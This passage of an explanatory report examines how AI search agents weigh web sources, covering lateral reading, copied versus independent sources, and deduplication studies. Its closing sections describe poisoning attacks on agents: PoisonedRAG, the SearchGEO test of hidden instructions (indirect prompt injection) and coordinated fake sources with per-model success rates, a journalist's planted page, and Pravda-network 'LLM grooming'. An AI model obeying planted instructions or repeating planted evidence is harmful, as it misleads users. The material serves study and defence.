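GPT-5 hardly did any extra checking when the results included the false article. It made an average of 6.61 tool calls per question, compared with 6.45 with normal results, even though the prompt instructed every model to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible. More searching alone would not have been enough. For a question about the maximum fine under an invented law, four or more articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, while the false one gave $8.7 million and cited a non-existent study. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

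Shah and Ozgur also gave people 50 questions from one of the worlds, with the same search tool. Participants got 98% right with normal results and 93% with the false article first. This shows that the questions were answerable, but it is a weak basis for comparing people with models. The sample was small, the same person answered each question under both conditions, and people were warned more explicitly than the models that some articles might be plausible but false.

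The experiment mainly tests whether agents compare coverage, which is only the last step of the procedure. Shah and Ozgur list clues such as agreement between articles, citations and the general quality of each site, but they don't mention pages about who owns a site. An agent that looked up the false article's publisher might have found nothing. Shah and Ozgur also avoided giving the models detailed instructions for judging sources, because they wanted to measure ordinary behaviour.

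GPT-5, the newest of the six models, came out in August 2025, so current agents may do much better. But Xiao and Yu's results suggest that the weakness persists, since nine of their ten more recent models gave the wrong answer more often when a wrong document came first. Some encouraging evidence comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), in which journalists and two NewsGuard researchers asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on recent false stories promoted by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some of the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this subject because it offers its own chatbot, which it says uses only the 12,000 or so sites that its staff rate as generally reliable.

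A 2025 competition came closer to testing lateral reading. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes how assessors researched 30 news articles by reading laterally and listed what a reader should know about each. For an article in *The Verge*, for example, the list included who owns the site and whether it had failed any recent fact-checks. Eight teams then used AI systems to write 250-word background reports on the articles.

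The reports fully covered 5.0% of the listed answers, partly covered 7.8%, contradicted 0.8% and missed the other 86.4%. With about 18 answers listed per article, a typical report fully covered only one. No 250-word report could have covered them all, and the systems had to use a fixed collection of documents that lacked some of the answers. The systems did better in a separate task where they only had to propose questions worth investigating. They seem to have been better at choosing questions about a publisher than at finding the answers and fitting them into a short report.

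No published test seems to have compared a current agent's answers with and without an explicit lateral-reading procedure. The results from students are encouraging, but the instructions that Pradhan and Goley gave to models often made them distrust good evidence along with bad. A prompt to "investigate the publisher" could have the same effect. Developers can enforce a procedure in a way teachers can't because, as Shah and Ozgur point out, software can force an agent to complete a checklist. For instance, it can reject a citation until the agent has searched for its publisher.

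### Newspapers with no known owner

Before the US elections of November 2026, somebody set up a network of websites that looked like local newspapers and promoted Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT's answers drew on these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. NPR found that about half of ChatGPT's responses about competitive House races, 19 in all, cited at least one article from the network (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*).

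When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a source of news about Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. It was one of ten such sites, each promoting a different candidate, in a group of 37.

Models that judge an unfamiliar site by its name are easy to fool. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a Llama model gave the unfamiliar address witneygazette.com a medium credibility rating because it mistook the site for a local news site for an English town.

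Lateral reading would have helped an agent judge the Beacon, even though it probably would not have revealed who ran the site. NPR's reporters could not find out, and several groups they contacted denied involvement or did not reply. A genuine local newspaper usually has named staff and is mentioned by other organisations, so an agent that found neither should have stopped treating the Beacon as a newspaper. Vertical reading would also have helped, since a glance at the site's list of stories would have raised the same suspicion. The agent could then have cited McCann's published plan, described as campaign material, along with whatever his opponents had published.

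### When searching makes things worse

Looking things up can also mislead. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported five experiments in which people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. The researchers warn of "data voids", subjects on which a search finds unreliable pages supporting a claim and little reliable material contradicting them. A new rumour can easily create a data void, because the people spreading it publish before anybody has checked it.

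This is a serious problem for an agent that responds to doubt by searching for the claim again in the same words. Lateral reading avoids some of it, because publishers are often older than their latest stories. An agent may find nothing reliable about a day-old rumour but years of reporting about the website that started it. This doesn't work if the website is as new as the rumour. Without reliable information, the agent has to leave the question open and must not treat several poor pages as a substitute for one good one. Somebody who expects such checks can also plant favourable pages about a site in advance.

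In *Amer Coll Peds criticism of Stanford study* (2023), the American College of Pediatricians objects instead that the fact checkers quickly looked up what others had written about the College, often before reading its whole statement on bullying. It contrasts them with the historians and students, who tended to judge the statement by its content and context. The College is defending itself, but part of its objection is sound. A group's size and political views can't show that its advice is wrong, and an agent that stopped after identifying the publisher would be judging the page by reputation alone.

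Few readers can properly assess medical or educational advice from the page alone. The historians who tried relied heavily on the list of references, which anyone can add. Knowing who had written the article also helped a fact checker understand it when he returned to it. The agent should therefore check the publisher, then go back to the claim and look for the research that should support the advice.

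The sites that an agent consults about a page must be trustworthy too, but checking each of them the same way would never end, because every check relies on more sites. The Wikipedia entry on the College linked to criticism from the Southern Poverty Law Center and the American Civil Liberties Union, which both oppose its positions on gay rights. An agent that started from the College's allies would have found a much kinder description. Even the assessors in the 2025 competition relied on Media Bias/Fact Check for some of their answers about publishers.

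An agent can limit this problem by collecting facts about a publisher instead of other people's verdicts. The College's supporters and critics disagree about whether it is a hate group, but they are much less likely to disagree about when it was founded, how many members it has or what is in its mission statement. Some facts can also be traced to someone who checked in person. The fact checker who investigated the Employment Policies Institute started from SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations. She followed its citation to a radio story about a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no evidence of an office there.

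## When does agreement between sources count as evidence?

A research agent often finds several sources that make the same claim. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached the claim independently. If ten newspapers reprint one news agency's story, an agent that reads all ten still has only one reporter's account. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in the case of experts who repeat a colleague's opinion.

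### What a second source adds

In the earlier example, a source asserted a claim 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false. Its statement raised the agent's belief from 20% to 69%, or odds of 9 to 4. If a second source of the same quality independently makes the same claim, the agent multiplies the odds by 9 again, which gives 81 to 4, or about 95%.

Now suppose there is a probability c that the second source copied the first. A copier repeats the claim whether or not it is true. If the second source didn't copy, it asserts the claim 90% or 10% of the time, as before. Its likelihood ratio is therefore:

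(c + 0.9 × (1 − c)) ÷ (c + 0.1 × (1 − c))

| Chance that the second source copied | Its likelihood ratio | Belief after both statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 95% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 92% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 80% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 73% |
| 100% | 1 | 69% |

Even a 10% chance that the second source copied the first nearly halves the ratio, because the second source then repeats a false claim 19% of the time instead of 10%, and a true one 91% of the time instead of 90%. When the chance of copying is 80%, about a dozen such sources add as much evidence as one independent source.

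The Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, applies the same reasoning to votes. If the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance of being right, above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. The majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

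But if 100 of the 101 members copy the remaining one, the majority is right only 60% of the time. And if 101 independent members are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time. So independence helps only if the sources are better than chance, though they needn't be much better. Four independent sources that agree, each right 66% of the time, would raise a belief from 20% to 78%, more than the single good source did.

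### Do followers count?

Goldman's warning that extra believers may add nothing rests on a short proof in *Experts*. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose that the guru and a follower both assert a claim. The likelihood ratio for their two statements together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by this fraction:

(chance that the follower agrees with the guru if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that the follower agrees with the guru if it is false)

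A blind follower agrees with a guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds none if the rate is the same for true and false claims. To add evidence, the follower has to be more likely to agree with the guru when he is right than when he is wrong. This could happen if the follower ran a separate experiment, or examined the guru's reasons and was prepared to reject them.

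The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field are often influenced by the same third expert even if they never influence each other. Web pages on the same subject probably share sources at least as often, so an agent should not assume they are independent either.

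David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. (He is not the C.A.J. Coady who criticised Hume.) Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his example of a weather forecaster whom sensible people believe because they know her record. Even if these people are bad at forecasting, they may be good at judging forecasters, and then their trust is evidence that she is reliable. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's later book, finds this argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for their view that humans are warming the planet, they are well placed to judge which colleagues to trust.

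A calculation with invented numbers suggests that Goldman and Coady are both partly right. Suppose an agent thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, with a likelihood ratio of 9, or a randomizer who makes a given prediction half the time whatever the weather will be. Her prediction alone raises the agent's confidence in the predicted outcome from 20% to 37%. The agent then learns that she has a follower, who follows 80% of good forecasters and 20% of randomizers. This raises the agent's confidence to 53%, although the follower knows nothing about tomorrow's weather.

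This follower also passes Goldman's test. Given what the agent knows, the follower is more likely to agree with the forecaster if her prediction is true (59%) than if it is false (30%). But followers of this kind only give evidence that the forecaster is good, so however many agree with her, they can't raise the agent's confidence in her prediction above 69%, the level it would reach if the agent knew she was good. Two good forecasters with separate data would raise it to 95%. Similarly, a careful newspaper that reprints an agency's story gives some evidence that the agency is reliable, but it does not independently confirm the event.

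*Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, uses a logic exam to explain a related objection from Lackey. Of three equally able friends, Anna gives one answer and Beth and Chad give the other, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Most people would say Chad's answer adds no support to Beth's. Lackey thinks it depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his agreement adds some support. If he parroted her, it adds none, but Lackey thinks this is because he formed his belief irrationally, so she sees no need for a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

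Barnett replies that such a rule is still needed, because dependence can arise among people who are all rational and have not copied one another. In Barnett's example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everybody applies their method perfectly. Dawn judges a chicken female, and the millions judge it male. The millions are in effect reporting one test, so it would be absurd to be almost certain that the chicken is male. Barnett proposes that an opinion adds no evidence if you could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion you already knew.

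A search for copied text would miss many cases in which sources rely on the same data. Two websites may calculate an inflation figure from the same official data, or two language models may give the same answer because they learned from much the same text. Their agreement may show that neither made a mistake of its own, but it can't reveal an error in the data they share.

Coady also applies his argument to rumours. He thinks people tend to pass on only rumours they find plausible, so a rumour that has spread widely usually deserves more belief. Alexandra objects that people also find a false rumour plausible when it fits their other false beliefs. Coady cites research showing that workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but colleagues often have a stake in the truth, can include people who know the facts, and learn who is unreliable, and these conditions often don't hold online.

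### How shared errors reveal copying

Pages often copy without giving credit, so an agent may have to infer the copying. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposes treating shared mistakes as evidence of it. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often give the same right answer but rarely make the same mistake.

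Their example has five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about all five.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
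| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, with one copying error. A simple majority vote therefore gives the wrong employer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy.

The method estimates whether two sources are dependent by comparing how probable their answers would be with and without copying. The figures below use the settings Dong and colleagues chose for a later test on real data: each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers.

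| Answers to one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 64% | 77% | multiplied by 1.2 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.04% | 16% | multiplied by 400 |
| They give different answers | 36% | 7% | divided by 5 |

The 0.04% figure is the chance that both sources are wrong (0.2 × 0.2) divided by the 100 wrong answers they could have chosen. If one source copies the other, both give the same wrong answer whenever the original is wrong (0.2) and the copier copies it (0.8), which happens 16% of the time.

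Sources 1 and 2 share three right answers and differ on two, which multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2³ ÷ 25, or about 0.07. A 20% probability of copying therefore falls to about 2%. Sources 3 and 4 share three wrong answers, which makes copying almost certain.

Like the Google method, this one alternates between two estimates, in this case of which answers are right and which sources copied. It counts a likely copy as a fraction of a vote instead of ignoring it, since copiers sometimes check or add information. It also uses differences in accuracy to work out who copied whom. If a bookshop's shared listings are much more accurate than the rest of its listings, the shop probably copied the shared ones.

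Dong and colleagues tested the method on lists of authors from 877 online bookshops. They checked the results for 100 random books against the names on the covers. Simple voting found the right authors for 71 books, and discounting copies raised this to 83. Their best version, which also allowed for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings, got 89. Being copied often was a poor sign of accuracy. Simple voting among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right just 58% of the time.

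The test needs many answers from each source, but an agent may have only one claim from each page. Some errors, such as an outdated address or a natural misspelling, are also common without copying. If half of all mistakes on a question were the same popular one, a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by only about 16, not 400. Dong and colleagues describe an extension that accounts for such common errors.

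### Wire copy, citations and dates

Copied wording is easier to spot than copied facts. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared the opening text of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their software linked two articles if they came from different outlets and shared about 60% or more of their combined five-word sequences. It found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles. The true figure is probably higher, because many matching articles were outside the sample.

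The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs, using an AI assistant and checking some of its labels themselves. News agencies accounted for 52 pairs, newspapers with the same owner for 40, and other licensed content, such as columns, for 22. Another eight reproduced the same press release, and one came from an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. An agent that looked only for news agency stories would miss more than half of the real copies.

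This kind of detection fails when text is reworded. The software caught 92% of reprints with the credit line, first line and last 30% of the text removed, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten while keeping the facts. As AI makes rewriting easier, differences in wording become weaker evidence that two pages are independent.

An agent can also follow citations and compare dates, as a Wikipedia case shows. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that the name had since appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a University of Chicago book. The Wikipedia article now cited a *Telegraph* article from 2010, two years after the edit, as evidence for the name.

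An agent that checked only whether the *Telegraph* supported the statement would have found that it did. Wikipedia's public edit history would have shown that the name appeared on Wikipedia two years before the *Telegraph* article. Randall found no earlier mention of the name online. This order doesn't prove copying, since a later writer may have found separate evidence, but it shows that Wikipedia can't have got the name from the *Telegraph* article.

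Dates can also be wrong. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention the "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* as an example of a false story that spread between sources. In 2008 a newspaper report of the airline's 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced without its date, and readers took it for current news. An agent should therefore compare the events a page describes with the date on it.

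### Repetition and language models

Language models often respond to repetition itself. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026), the study in which most models preferred institutions to individuals. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which was right.

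Schuster and colleagues showed each model the pair without sources, then with them, and measured how much the sources changed the probability the model gave each answer. Governments ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers. The researchers then added support for the answer backed by social media in three ways, while one government source backed the other answer.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in the models' preference |
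|---|---|
| Two users, with a separate copy of the table for each | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

Showing the table twice made all 13 models favour the social media answer, even when both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models kept their original preference for the government answer. This is almost the opposite of what the evidence warrants, because a second user might have separate information and a second copy from the same user adds none.

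Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let "simple repetition" influence them. This strengthened the original preferences but in most cases didn't fully restore them.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B, so that its answer probabilities when a table was repeated matched the original model's when no table was repeated. They trained it on newspapers and named people, then tested it on governments and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when the model chose between a government source and a claim with no source, and by 78.3% when it chose between a government source and a social media user. In the first comparison, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

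These results come from older models that had to answer without reasoning. Schuster and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked in their artificial set-up. On the web, an agent would first have to find the duplicates, and deleting them without considering their sources could remove information about who had endorsed a claim.

Metales and colleagues found a similar weakness in four models that judged false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

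| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but overreacted to it. It accepted a claim 64% of the time when it saw one report, but never when the note said that three reports shared one source. It called most of those claims false, even though three copies of a report are worth no less than one. When it was allowed to answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is more reasonable.

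### Tracing a claim to its origin

The most direct remedy is to count the origins of the evidence instead of the pages that report it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) does this with a reward model, which scores an agent's answers during training. The model groups the sources an agent cites by "evidence root", meaning the interview, experiment or dataset that produced the evidence, so reprints and paraphrases of the same evidence share a root. An answer passes only if the sources cited for its main claim have at least two roots.

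In medicine, several papers can come from one trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) counts evidence as independent only if it comes from a different study, trial or group of participants, so a follow-up report or subgroup analysis doesn't qualify. These papers may still add information, such as longer-term results. But if the trial happened to put healthier patients in the treatment group, every paper based on it could have the same error. The paper found that language models give too much weight to multiple papers from one trial, even when they can recognise that the papers share a source.

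Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested whether models notice that a chain of citations ends in a single weak source. In one of their 100 invented cases, five pages agree that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but all of them depend on an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. For 96 of the cases, the researchers also wrote a version with at least two independent primary records. They tested twelve models, including these seven:

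| Model | Presented the weakly sourced claim as established | Presented the well-sourced claim as established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |

The newer models did far better, but some of them may have been reacting to the wording of the original post. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only the citations, just GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3 clearly distinguished claims with one shared origin from claims with two independent ones. Haiku and Sonnet treated most of the claims with a shared origin as established. They had apparently noticed that the forum poster was guessing, but not that the other pages depended on the post.

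As with track records, models often failed to use what they could recognise. Jiao and colleagues gave the worst-performing model a complete map of who cited whom, and it still presented the claim as established in 22 of 30 cases. When they told it that the evidence had one weak origin, it never presented the claim as established.

Information about where a claim came from can also get lost when one model summarises evidence for another, as happens in multi-agent research systems. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly judged the sourcing in 97 of 100 weak cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's judgement to the summary reduced this to 3. A developer could therefore have a capable model trace the sources once and pass on its judgement in a separate field. Tracing would be harder on the open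 web than in these tests, because many pages don't cite their sources.

Another option is to remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9%. For claims that a language model had reworded, the share fell to 14% with the help of a second detector. Acceptance of true claims fell too, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

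### When honest sources agree

Such filters penalise true claims partly because honest observers of the same fact also agree. Every accurate report of an election gives the same vote totals, and two good witnesses to a car crash will name the same colour of car. Goldman notes that reliable sources are never independent in the ordinary statistical sense, because one source's report makes a matching report from another more likely. They are independent in the sense that matters here if their reports are no longer correlated once we account for whether the claim is true. An agent that treated all similar reports as copies would discard some of its best evidence.

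Reporters who cover an event separately tend to interview different people and notice different things. The second detector that Metales and colleagues used therefore measures how many of the people, places and organisations in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one. It distinguished machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of the ordinary news articles that drew on the same source as another. When the rewriter also added invented details, phi4's acceptance of false claims rose from 14% to 34%. The detectors also can't identify publishers who coordinate a false story without copying one another's text.

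An agent should therefore also ask how each source could have gotten its information. A local paper that sent someone to a council meeting could have learned firsthand how the council voted, and the council's own minutes would record the vote. A travel blog that mentions the vote a month later probably got it from one of them. If the agent still can't tell whether two pages are independent, it can give the second page partial weight. For two sources as good as those in the opening example, an agent that treats copying as 50% likely would raise its belief from 69% to 80%, instead of to 95%.

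## Can an agent withstand planted pages?

Some people publish web pages in the hope that AI agents will find and believe them. A company may want agents to recommend its supplement, and a government may want them to repeat its account of a war. A poisoned source is a page or collection of documents that an outsider has planted or altered to mislead its readers, human or machine. Poisoned sources are harder to handle than ordinary unreliable pages because the outsider can adapt to the agent's rules, for example by inventing a research institute if agents trust institutes, or by publishing several pages that agree if agents look for agreement.

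A planted page can contain hidden instructions, such as a command to recommend a certain product. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A planted page can also contain false evidence, such as an invented clinical trial, and leave the agent to draw the conclusion. False evidence is the harder problem. Developers can train a model not to obey instructions it finds on web pages, since it should take instructions only from its user and developer, but they can't train it to ignore the evidence it was sent to find.

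### Fake products in real search results

In 2024, Zou, Geng and colleagues released PoisonedRAG, an early demonstration of an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document collection and a language model answers from them. They presented it at a security conference in 2025. A few planted passages could make the model give an answer the attacker chose, for example that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain.

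In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how agents that search the web respond to false evidence. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service for an attacker to promote. Thirteen models answered every question seven times, once with ordinary Google results and six times with planted material among them, for a total of 308 cases per model.

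An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a caveat such as advice to see a doctor. No model recommended one when the results were clean. The attack success rate is the share of the 264 attacked cases in which the model did. It ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Planted material | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
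|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search summary of a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three fake sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three fake sources linked by citations | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The first two attacks hid text in the same places, so their results differed because of the content of the text. Gemini 3 Flash almost always ignored hidden commands but was more easily misled by hidden claims about a study. In the last attack, a review cited a fake authority and a forum post cited both. This attack was the most successful on average, although the citations led back to a single invented finding.

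Linked fake sources succeeded in 66% of cases about consumer technology but only 18% of cases about finance. Cheaper models tended to do worse than more expensive ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the invented product in 12.5% of attacks, while the larger Sonnet never did. DeepSeek's V4 Flash did so in 20.1% and its V4 Pro in 9.1%. Chen and colleagues worry that users who choose a cheaper service may get weaker protection without knowing it.

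Even failed attacks sometimes influenced the answer. The researchers scored how far each answer moved from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15% of the failed attacks with linked sources, the score was at least 0.3 higher than for the same model's answer to clean results. Asking a model to review its own work would probably not catch many successful attacks. On consumer technology questions, models gave their own corrupted answers an average credibility score of 0.61, while a separate model that did not know about the attack gave them 0.30.

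The most resistant models seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini, which failed in only two attacks, averaged only 1.4 searches per case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on what it already knew. Searching more did not guarantee safety, since DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and still failed more often than either model.

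Sonnet's score of zero does not prove that it is immune. A model that failed in 1% of attacks would still have about a 7% chance of resisting all 264. The attacks were not tailored to any particular model, and an attacker could keep trying until something worked. On the other hand, SearchGEO guaranteed that the planted pages would appear in the agent's first search, which a real attacker would have to achieve. The results therefore measure how agents respond to planted pages but don't show how often agents would encounter them.

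### More fake sources or more copies

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to test how the number of planted results affects the attack's success rate. When the fake sources agreed but did not cite one another, the rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single forged authority two or three times had almost no effect.

The increase is roughly what one would expect if each fake source independently had a 39% chance of persuading the model. At least one of two would then succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of three 77% of the time. The model apparently didn't give the pages less weight when several unfamiliar ones promoted the same unknown product. If it had treated them as probably sharing an author, the second and third pages should have added very little, as the earlier formula for copied sources shows.

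These results seem to contradict *Whose Facts Win?*, in which repeating a table strongly influenced models, while naming a second supporter above the same table had little effect. But the two tests differ in several ways:

- **The decision:** Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two answers without reasoning, and measured small changes in probability. Chen and colleagues let agents search and write freely, and counted only outright recommendations.
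- **The other evidence:** a repeated table made up two of the three tables that a model saw, and the facts were fictional. A repeated web page made up at most three of ten results, on subjects the model already knew something about.
- **The second source:** in Schuster's test, the second supporter's table was identical to the first. In SearchGEO, each new source brought a new name and also new text.

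The last difference may matter most. Both results make sense if models are influenced by text that looks like additional evidence, no matter who is named as its source. The two tests also used different models.

The position of the fake sources in SearchGEO's search results made no clear difference, although Xiao and Yu found that rank strongly affected agents. The two findings probably differ because SearchGEO's search tool returned the text of most pages along with the results, so the agent didn't have to choose which ones to open. Rank also had little effect in Xiao and Yu's experiment when models received all the evidence at once.

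### A hot dog champion

Planting a page is easiest on a subject that nobody else has written about. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain (2026), who works for the BBC, describes how he got both companies' chatbots to say that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. He did this by publishing an article that made the claim on his own website, which took him 20 minutes. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed almost no searches for the topic, so his page had little competition.

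Shopping questions provide some evidence, from late 2026, of how often planted pages get into chatbots' answers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites, such as shops impersonating real retailers, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it. The problem was worse for smaller brands, which probably have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

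### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of large-scale planting is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a NewsGuard report, say that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and mainly targeted AI models rather than human readers. They tested ten chatbots and found that 33% of the answers repeated the network's false claims. The test covered 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic of flooding the web with material so that it enters models' training data or search results.

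*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Britain and Switzerland, asking each question four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

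All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and none in answers to broad questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations mostly to data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating answers that endorsed a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. Their own study was small, and they describe it as preliminary.

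The two explanations are compatible, as Lawfare argues, because a propagandist can deliberately publish where nobody else does. Alyukov and colleagues also accept that people can create data voids artificially. An agent that finds only planted pages faces the same problem whether the pages were meant for machines or people.

Three studies from 2026 extend the comparison. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian group under EU sanctions. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked two models about subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. In the largest test, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro asked five models 6,000 questions drawn from Kremlin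 propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers that supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, mostly narrow | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned group | about 17% |
| GDI | Data voids | 20% (Claude Sonnet 5), 34% (Mistral Large) |
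| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda and ordinary news | under 10% |

The studies used different models and definitions, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The figures suggest that chatbots rarely endorse Kremlin propaganda when asked ordinary questions, but do so much more often when the questions target gaps in reliable coverage. Greene and Shapiro found lower rates for general questions about Ukraine than for questions based on propaganda.

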